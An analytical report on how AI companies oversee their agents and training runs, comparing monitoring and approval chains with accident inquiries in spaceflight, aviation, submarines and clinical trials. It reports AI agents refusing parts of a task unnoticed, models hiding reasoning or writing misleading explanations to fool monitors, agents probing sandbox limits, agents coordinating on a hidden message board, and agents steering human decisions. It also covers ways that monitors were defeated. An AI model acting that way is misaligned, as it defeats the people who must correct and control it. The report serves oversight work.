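Anthropic may already be in this position. According to Business Standard, its engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Some of that wait is probably time when the person is asleep or in a meeting,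 so the figure doesn't measure how long careful review takes.

### How much do people read?

Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside AI companies. The figure combines several measurements with different denominators. In the table, a transcript is the record of an agent's session, which can contain many decisions.

| Step | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
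| Anthropic's live monitor blocks an action | 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000 | More than 1 billion agent decisions in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's later check flags a transcript | 0.1–0.2%, or roughly 100,000 a week | All transcripts on its most-used internal platform |
| A person at Anthropic reads a flagged transcript | 0.05%, or about 50 a week | The 100,000 flagged transcripts |
| A person at Anthropic reads any transcript in this process | 0.00005–0.0001% | An estimated 50–100 million transcripts a week |
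| OpenAI escalates a transcript for review | 0.001–0.01% | Internal transcripts of coding agents |

The numbers of blocked actions and flagged transcripts come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. The company's August Risk Report also gives the figure of about 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues calculated it. If 100,000 flags represent one or two in every thousand transcripts, there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts. They inferred the range for OpenAI from a document it published in March.

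These percentages cover only dedicated safety review. The table doesn't count engineers who read an agent's code before using it, though they are also reviewing the agent's work. Anthropic also has a software monitor that checks 100% of its agents' actions on this platform.

Reading 50 million transcripts a week, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200,000 people working full time. Oversight therefore depends on how well the software chooses the few transcripts that people see. If 50 of the 50 million contained something serious, someone who read 50 at random each week would find one about once every 400 years, while perfect software would give that person all 50 every week. So when people read only a tiny share of the transcripts, oversight could be excellent or almost nonexistent.

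#### When many alerts arrive at once

Human reviewers may also be overwhelmed in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear if people could process only 50 a week. The example is too pessimistic if it refers to ordinary flags, because Anthropic already gets about 100,000 of those a week and software deals with most of them. The backlog would build up only if all 5,000 needed a person's attention. Anthropic may also be choosing to read 50 a week when it could manage more.

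Responses can be slow even when there is only one alert. During OpenAI's September incident, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The 2.5-hour delay came after that review began, so a faster AI reviewer would have made little difference. Anthropic reports that people almost always review the transcripts selected for them within a week. That may be soon enough to find a recurring problem in the model's behaviour before the next training run, but it is far too late to stop a break-in.

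### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers can find things that people would never have had time to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that after Anthropic discovered the filters were off, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. At one minute per chat, a person would have needed more than a thousand working years to do the same search.

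AI reviewers can also block actions before they cause harm. Anthropic's live monitor usually checks an action within seconds, and its block rate implies that it stopped at least 21,000 actions in August. Neither this number nor the 1,197 flagged transcripts measures accuracy, because some of the blocked actions may have been harmless and nobody has published how many dangerous ones got through.

The invented training run from earlier shows how such a reviewer might help. The critic expected 3,000 cases of cheating in 500,000 attempts. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest attempts. It flags 2,400 real cases and 4,970 false ones, so about a third of its flags are correct. A person who reads 50 flagged attempts will see about 16 cases of cheating, but would probably see none in 50 attempts picked at random from the whole run.

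The other 600 cases are among the 492,630 attempts that the AI reviewer didn't flag. People who read only the flagged attempts will never see these cases, which may all involve a kind of cheating that the AI reviewer doesn't recognise. The team could look for them by also reading some unflagged attempts, chosen at random. Reading 500 would give it a 46% chance of finding at least one missed case, and reading 2,000 would give it a 91% chance. If the kind of cheating is unfamiliar, the team could learn what to search for from just one example.

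### What AI reviewers miss

If the reviewer is a version of the model it reviews, similar training has probably given them similar weaknesses, so they will tend to miss the same problems. Business Standard also reported that some advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. An AI reviewer that relies on those explanations could be fooled too.

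Several failures at Anthropic show that problems can go undetected even when the company has the records. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, one of the April break-ins went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Webull reported another case, in which Claude agents refused to do parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual check three days later. The failure was minor, but it occurred in alignment research, where an unnoticed gap could distort the evidence reviewers rely on.

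Monitoring can also fail because it doesn't cover all activity. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring its frontier models in most but not all settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that by the end of August the company had expanded its later check beyond high-risk evaluations and training to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

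Deliberate tests are more informative than counts of past failures. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who played the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort, though METR thought this would be very hard for current models. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers by planting failures in real transcripts.

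Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what these systems pass on. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its AI summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Companies could test the whole process by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the people. US airport security similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays that screeners watch. The companies' results would probably be too optimistic, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

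### Approving what an agent recommends

People still make the most important decisions, including whether to start a large training run, but a person can have the final say and contribute very little to the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. If an AI agent designs a run, tests it and summarises the results, the research lead who signs the approval may have only formal authority.

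An Anthropic trial suggests that this concern is realistic. Researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. The agents had a large effect if participants would otherwise have chosen it half the time, but a small one if they would have chosen it 80% of the time. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also warned that its own "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

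AI companies disagree about how much authority to give their models. Business Standard reports that Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, accused Anthropic of being too willing to let AI make decisions that belong to people. Amodei called the accusation absurd. He supports more autonomy in areas such as driving and drug discovery, but thinks companies may need to restrict autonomy for alignment research and for systems that help build more capable versions of themselves.

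That would cover much of the work behind a training run, but a restriction only helps if everyone knows which decisions it includes. In November Anthropic told investors that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but it did not specify which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may make, such as approving large runs or weakening the oversight of agents, and to report any case where an agent makes one anyway.

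A company can also delay the work until people have time to review it. After Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments, it built a new classifier to monitor them and resumed most of the training. It kept some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them manually.

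## What can be learned from spaceflight, aviation, submarines and clinical trials?

In the industries David Robinson wanted OpenAI to learn from, official inquiries have traced who approved a dangerous activity, what they knew and who could have stopped it. AI companies mostly lack such inquiries. The space shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and the RAF's Nimrod all passed formal reviews before their fatal accidents. The US Navy's submarine safety programme and the committees that monitor clinical trials have better records.

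### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that the launch had passed four levels of review. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates. The shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, then reviewed the whole vehicle, and Jesse Moore, a senior official at headquarters, chaired the final review on 15 January. The certificate Joseph Kilminster signed for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, didn't mention any O-ring problem, and neither did the several inches of paper from the other reviews.

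People lower down knew much more. NASA had classified the seal in 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. They feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

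Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

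Hardy's remark suggests that Thiokol had a veto in practice, since NASA was unlikely to launch if the company held firm. But its managers held that veto, and the Commission concluded that they gave way to please a major customer. At NASA, the people who could have cancelled the launch never heard the objection. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the argument over the O-rings because he thought his own level of management had settled it. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

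The burden of proof had also changed. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it felt it had to prove that the booster would fail. The engineers had too little data to prove that. If losing a crew is a hundred times as bad as a delay, the earlier formula implies stopping the launch when the chance of a serious flaw exceeds about 1%. The engineers were arguing as if they had to show that this chance was close to 100%.

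Mulloy did have arguments. Soot had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which made the link with cold less clear, and he objected to inventing a new temperature limit the night before a launch. If NASA and Thiokol had agreed on a limit months earlier, the engineers would not have had to persuade managers that night to delay a scheduled launch.

### How anomalies come to seem normal

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the work of sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan argued that managers and engineers had gradually come to accept a fault that the original design didn't allow, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

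Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When they first found damage, they analysed it, decided that the rings had enough margin and approved the next flight. They compared later damage with what they had already accepted, so each increase looked small. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. This margin was reassuring only if the cold didn't change how the joint behaved, which was the point in dispute.

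Past success made the fault look safer than the evidence justified. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. By the rule used earlier for escape attempts, 24 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 3/24, or 12.5%, with 95% confidence. Even that bound holds only if the next flight resembles the previous ones, and none of those had been so cold.

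The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a similar progression, in which NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a flight risk. But the Commission emphasised poor communication and pressure from NASA more than Vaughan did. Better reporting and stronger vetoes should help if people mainly concealed problems or gave way to pressure. But if they followed the rules and still gradually accepted more risk, a company also needs someone who compares each new result with the original requirement instead of with the latest exception.

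An AI team could drift in the same way. Suppose agents probe the limits of their sandbox during one run and nothing bad happens. The team records the behaviour as known and harmless, and in the next run it investigates only probing that is worse than before. After ten runs, the team could be ignoring behaviour that would have led it to stop the first run.

### Columbia and the case for a separate authority

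NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years after Challenger. Foam insulation broke off the fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and damaged a wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that over 22 years NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue. After a strike two missions earlier, NASA had used the next launch review only to restate old reasons for not worrying. The manager who chaired the mission team during Columbia's flight later admitted in an email that the reasoning was "lousy".

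While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the damage was dangerous without the photographs that could have shown it. They estimated the damage with a computer model, but the piece of foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the senior managers' meeting, where the safety staff were largely silent.

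The Board thought that the way NASA paid and organised its safety staff helped explain this silence. Programmes bought safety services from NASA's centres, so they funded the people who checked their work. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The shuttle programme also controlled the waivers. It had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards in its most critical category, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

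The Board therefore recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters and separate from the people responsible for schedule and budget. It would set the technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counts as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define anomalies is important because it can determine which problems get reported. The booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office never received the reports that would have shown a trend.

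This technical authority would do more than audit. An auditor can report that a team broke a rule, but the team may have got a waiver first. If only the technical authority can grant waivers, a manager short of time has to persuade someone who gains nothing from the launch. At OpenAI, by contrast, the leaders who can refuse a training run may also be responsible for delivering it.

NASA had already been told most of this. After Challenger, it created a headquarters safety office but didn't give the office direct authority over safety work or centralise the funding. Government auditors criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, and in 2002 a task force proposed that launches should need three "keys", one held by an independent safety function. Spaceflight Now reported the Board's conclusion that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of Challenger.

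The Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again, according to Warwick. Reviewers judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15, BTW Media reported, but the next shuttle to fly shed a large piece of foam in July 2005. The reforms improved NASA's process but couldn't make up for the gaps in its knowledge of the foam.

### The 737 MAX and reviewers on the maker's payroll

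Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing, for example, pays the salaries of engineers who act for the FAA. This saves public money and uses people who know the aircraft well, but the engineers' legal duty can conflict with their employer's schedule.

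*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

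Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, allowing it to move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA officials who had assessed the earlier version didn't know how much it had changed. An approved training run could go wrong in a similar way if the team later gives the model another tool or lets it work for longer. Each change might look minor to the team, while the reviewers still believe the run follows the design they approved.

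Delegation doesn't fully explain the 737 MAX crashes. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. As the outside authority, the FAA had this evidence and the power to ground the fleet, but it chose to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash followed about three months after the estimate.

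The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which employees represent it and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. Congress kept the system of delegation, presumably because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' expertise.

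### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. The Ministry of Defence's recently completed safety case for the Nimrod fleet should have identified this danger.

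*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's Nimrod team drew up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000 (Pennington, *Normalisation of Deviance*). Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the project's members signed off the supposedly finished safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. It had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that led to the fire.

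The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, so they collected support for a conclusion they already believed. The inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. QinetiQ's independence did little to correct this, because the inquiry found that it had not read BAE's reports before supporting the sign-off. BAE maintained that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

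Industries had adopted safety cases partly to avoid this kind of box-ticking. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether following design rules encouraged developers to think comprehensively about safety. The Nimrod safety case shows that people can fill in a safety case as mechanically as a checklist. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that consultants wrote safety cases for operators, and that auditors followed the paper trail without asking whether the safety case was any good.

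Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended making them short and easy to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the crews and engineers who used the aircraft. Almost none of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) he praised the new Military Aviation Authority for acting on them quickly.

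Writing safety cases in-house is compatible with independent review, because writing a case and challenging it are different jobs. The people who operate a system know where it departs from its design, so they should help write the case. At an AI company, they include the engineers who maintain the sandbox and the staff who answer alerts at night. Someone else should then try to prove the case wrong. OpenAI's written critique could help too, if the critic reads the evidence and not just the slides.

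### SUBSAFE after the loss of Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, and all 129 people on board died. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the submarine then lost power and couldn't surface. The Navy started its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, two months later.

The programme covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that bring a submarine back to the surface if water gets in. A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the nuclear power plants. Because the scope is this narrow, engineers can list the parts the programme covers and specify what each must withstand.

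The Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence for every such part, which is a record of a measurement, test or inspection that someone else can verify. An experienced welder's assurance that a joint is sound doesn't count. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the joint as uncertified even if it is probably fine. After Thresher sank, the Navy limited how deep existing submarines could dive until they had completed the new certification.

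Three parties share authority over a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for its cost and schedule, an independent technical authority decides which engineering solutions are acceptable, and a separate safety and quality office checks compliance. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that the programme manager may choose only from the solutions the technical authority accepts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that managers couldn't adapt the requirements on their own and that budget pressure had relatively little influence on the programme.

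Auditors inspect individual submarines before certification and also check whether shipyards and Navy offices follow the rules. After problems with SUBSAFE in the early 1980s, the Navy reviewed the programme and created the separate safety office in 1985. New staff learn in detail how Thresher was lost, which may help people who have never seen a serious accident take tedious records seriously.

Naval Reactors has other practices that AI companies could adopt. Its director serves for at least eight years, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms that leadership can decline to renew. Naval Reactors' leaders also encourage minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must critically examine it themselves. Under that rule, the silence at the end of the Challenger conference call would have been a reason to ask more questions.

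### Committees that watch a trial's results

In a clinical trial, unlike a submarine inspection, the danger may become visible only after the work has started. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial team who examine the results as they come in. The researchers and the sponsor normally don't see comparisons between the treatment groups during the trial, so their hopes for the treatment can't influence how the interim results are interpreted. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor usually makes the final decision.

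The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, shows how much this can matter. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial to test whether they did.

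Patients first took a drug to see whether it suppressed their irregular heartbeats. If it did, the researchers randomly assigned them to continue on the drug or take a placebo. In April 1989 the monitoring committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute agreed. The investigators reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo.

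Chance was a very unlikely explanation. Among these patients, 42 had died of a disturbed heart rhythm or suffered a cardiac arrest, 33 of them on the drugs. If the drugs made no difference, each case would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. The probability that at least 33 of 42 would fall in the drug group is then

[C(42, 33) + C(42, 34) + … + C(42, 42)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.00014,

or roughly one in 7,400, where C(42, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 42 cases. The committee looked at the data more than once, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely, but not nearly enough to explain this result.

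The drugs had passed the test doctors relied on, because they suppressed the irregular beats in these patients, but they increased deaths. A training team faces the same danger if a model's score on an alignment test improves while its behaviour outside the test gets worse. The committee only had to count deaths in two comparable groups to detect the harm, without understanding how the drugs killed people.

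#### Setting the rule before seeing the results

Monitoring committees usually agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping, because repeated checks would otherwise produce too many false alarms. If researchers test the accumulating results of a useless treatment five times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A common solution is to demand very strong evidence early and relax the threshold later.

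The same problem would arise in the imagined six-week training run if the team tested a checkpoint every week. Suppose each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. With a 1% error rate per test, it falls to about 6%. A stricter threshold would also miss more real problems, so the company has to weigh a needless pause against a missed danger. It can do this more calmly before the run starts than in week five, when a pause might delay a launch.

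The rule should also cover outcomes nobody expects. Many doctors found it hard to believe that the heart drugs could be harmful, and the trial's original statistical plan focused on whether they helped. The committee also adopted a threshold for harm. An AI company that tests only whether training has improved a model's alignment should likewise decide in advance how much worse the alignment would have to get for the company to stop the run.

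### How strong is this evidence?

Accident inquiries are good at showing how one failure happened, but they reveal little about how often the same practice causes harm, because nobody sets up a commission when managers overrule their engineers and the launch goes well. If NASA had overruled similar objections 20 times without an accident, the events before Challenger would look less unusual, though the practice might still have been reckless. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

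SUBSAFE has the opposite problem, because its evidence is an absence of accidents. Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost only one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. However, only three of the 16 losses came after 1945, so the rate had already fallen by about half before SUBSAFE began. The Navy also improved its designs, materials and training over the same period. No comparable fleet went without SUBSAFE, so nobody can separate the effect of its reviews from that of the other improvements.

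SUBSAFE's record also covers only protection from flooding. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because of the cost of repairs. The fire doesn't count against SUBSAFE's record on flooding, but it shows why good results against one risk shouldn't be taken as evidence that others are under control.

The Aerospace Corporation, an independent non-profit organisation, verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready for launch. The Columbia Board reported a 2.9% probability of failure for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches. If the check alone explained the gap, it would prevent four out of five failures. But the Air Force may also have used more mature rockets and spent more on each launch, so the effect of the check is probably smaller.

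Clinical trials provide the firmest evidence. Random assignment shows that encainide and flecainide killed patients, although it doesn't show that committees in general make good decisions. Still, the researchers had planned to continue the trial for longer, so the committee's recommendation to stop almost certainly prevented deaths among the participants.

### How a training run compares

| | Space shuttle | Airliner | Submarine under SUBSAFE | Clinical trial | Frontier training run |
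|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | Many, but NASA misjudged important ones | Many, from decades of crashes | Yes, mainly flooding and failure to surface | Some; unexpected harm can show in deaths and illness | Some; new behaviour appears as models improve |
| Stable design | Partly; it was still experimental | Mostly, with new risks when the maker changes it | Mostly, between refits | Yes; a protocol fixes the treatment | No; training changes the model |
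| Measurable limits | Some, but none for O-ring temperature | Yes, for most parts | Yes, such as pressure and depth | Yes, differences between groups | Some for containment, few for alignment |
| Stopping rules | Yes, but managers could waive some | The regulator can ground a fleet | No full certification without evidence | Usually set in advance | Vetoes and automatic pauses at OpenAI; few published thresholds |
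| Outside authority | Weak; safety staff depended on the programme | A regulator, which delegates checks to the maker | Separate authorities inside the Navy | An outside committee advises the sponsor | Some outside assessors, without a veto |

The space shuttle is probably the closest match to a frontier training run. The Columbia Board criticised NASA for treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was still experimental, and a frontier training run is even more experimental. The authorities in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, belong to the Navy, so its record also suggests that a separate authority inside an organisation can work if the people responsible for the schedule don't control it. A company with powerful commercial interests may find this separation harder to sustain than a navy that has lost its own sailors.

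### What could AI companies copy now?

A company could start with a narrow programme for containment, modelled on SUBSAFE. It would cover every way a model could get out of its sandbox and every mechanism for shutting the run down. Each item would need a recorded test that someone outside the team could repeat, and the research lead couldn't waive a missing test. In the imagined run, the records would contain no test of the package cache, so the run would have to wait until someone tested it. Nobody would need to estimate the chance of an escape to justify the delay.

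Several other features need no new science:

- A technical authority with its own budget could grant all waivers, and each waiver could expire after a fixed time.
- An unresolved objection could go to the person who makes the final decision in the objector's own words. After Thiokol's break, NASA heard only the managers' conclusion.
- Reviewers could approve a precise configuration, so that a new tool or a longer run would need another approval.
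- People outside the training team could see test results first and apply stopping rules agreed before the run.

These measures could generate thousands of records that slow research without making it safer, just as the Nimrod's safety case failed to make the aircraft safer. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the list short and asking auditors to repeat some of the tests.

Other features depend on knowledge that AI developers don't have. A submarine engineer can calculate the pressure on a joint at a given depth, but nobody can calculate how much training will make a model deceptive. An AI company can compare a new checkpoint with an old one, much as clinical researchers compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, but the most serious harms may be too rare to count or may never appear during a test. Requiring more signatures wouldn't supply the missing knowledge,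 and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

### Does the comparison mislead?

There is a good argument that lessons from these fields transfer poorly to AI. A capable model might look for weaknesses in its safeguards and behave better during an inspection, unlike the seawater that a submarine must keep out. Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which harmed a limited number of people. Society may not get many chances to learn this way from AI if one failure could spread across the world's computers. Borrowing the language of aviation could also add to the false assurance that critics already see in safety cases. A company might then do better to refuse the most dangerous runs than to build an elaborate process for approving them.

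The counterargument is that the inquiries were mostly about people. Moore and Aldrich approved a launch without knowing about the O-ring waivers, and OpenAI's leaders allowed evaluations to resume in July 2026 without knowing about the agents' message board. Neither failure depended on how rockets or neural networks work. Managers in any field can also make objectors prove that something is unsafe, and they may be more tempted to do so when the danger is poorly understood, since objectors will rarely have conclusive data.

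Both arguments seem right, but about different parts of the decision. The comparison holds best for containment and for who may overrule whom. It is weakest for alignment, which nobody can yet test reliably. The Navy faced similar uncertainty about its older submarines after Thresher sank. It kept them in shallower water until it had evidence that they could safely go deeper, rather than scrapping them all or assuming they were safe. An AI company could similarly limit the tools, computing power and network access of a model whose alignment it can't yet establish.

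## Can auditors and outside evaluators find what the company's own chain misses?

Outsiders have found problems a company's own staff missed. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. But they had no authority over training runs, and none of the agreements AI companies have announced since appears to let an evaluator stop one.

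The table starts with the reviewers closest to the training team.

| Reviewer | Access | Timing | Who pays | Publication | Power over a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Potentially all internal records | Yearly to continuous | The company | Reports to the board | None, but the board can act |
| Invited evaluator | Selected models, documents and answers | Mostly before release, or once a risk report exists | Varies; METR relies on donations | By agreement, often with redactions | None |
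| Embedded evaluator | From a few approved items to roughly what an employee sees | During training and internal use | Donors or the company | Some need approval; most face redactions | None |
| Regulator under a disclosure law | Reports the company writes | Every quarter in California | The company bears the cost of reporting | Partly private | None from the reports alone |
| Proposed industry standards body | Models that companies submit | Up to 30 days before release | AI companies | Undecided | None, but it might eventually block a release |

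### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers they examine don't control what directors hear. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have internal auditors, but most of the AI companies' frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored don't mention them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies need internal auditors because outside evaluations concentrate on models and largely ignore the organisations that develop them.

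Audits can work at three levels. A model-level audit checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model behaves, and whether its safeguards work. A system-level audit covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, how concerns reach those people and who can override them. Model-level audits cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, because models and attacks keep changing. Governance audits are cheap and stay useful for longer, but they reveal little about the model.

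An auditor of the imagined software model's run could work at all three levels:

- **Governance:** compare the time of the approval with the time the first job started, check that the team ran the configuration the leaders had approved, and find out whether the leaders read the critic's objections in full.
- **System:** choose several alerts from the log, time the response to each, and ask for the record of the package cache test.
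- **Model:** repeat some of the escape tests, and read a random sample of training attempts that the monitor didn't flag.

Such an audit might have caught some of the failures described earlier. An auditor who compared the versions of GPT-4 with the Deployment Safety Board's records would have found the missing approvals, roughly as Helen Toner did. An auditor could also have followed up the alert of 27 June 2026 and told OpenAI's leaders about the agents' message board before the leaders allowed evaluations to resume.

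Whether auditors find what the company's own chain misses depends on whether they arrive in time. If an audit takes place on one day a year and a six-week run starts at a random time, the chance that the audit falls during the run is 6/52, or about 12%. With quarterly audits, it is 6/13, or about 46%. Gomez and colleagues therefore also consider continuous auditing and rapid reviews outside the normal schedule, though more frequent audits take up more of the development and safety teams' time.

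Companies also have to decide who does the audit. Their own staff can see secrets with less risk of a leak, but an outside firm is more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two by having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The executive could give each specialist a different level of access or have them work in a secure room. An auditor who owns company shares isn't fully independent, even if they report to the board.

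### What invited evaluators have found

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early checkpoints before release since GPT-4. Government bodies do some of this work under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user.

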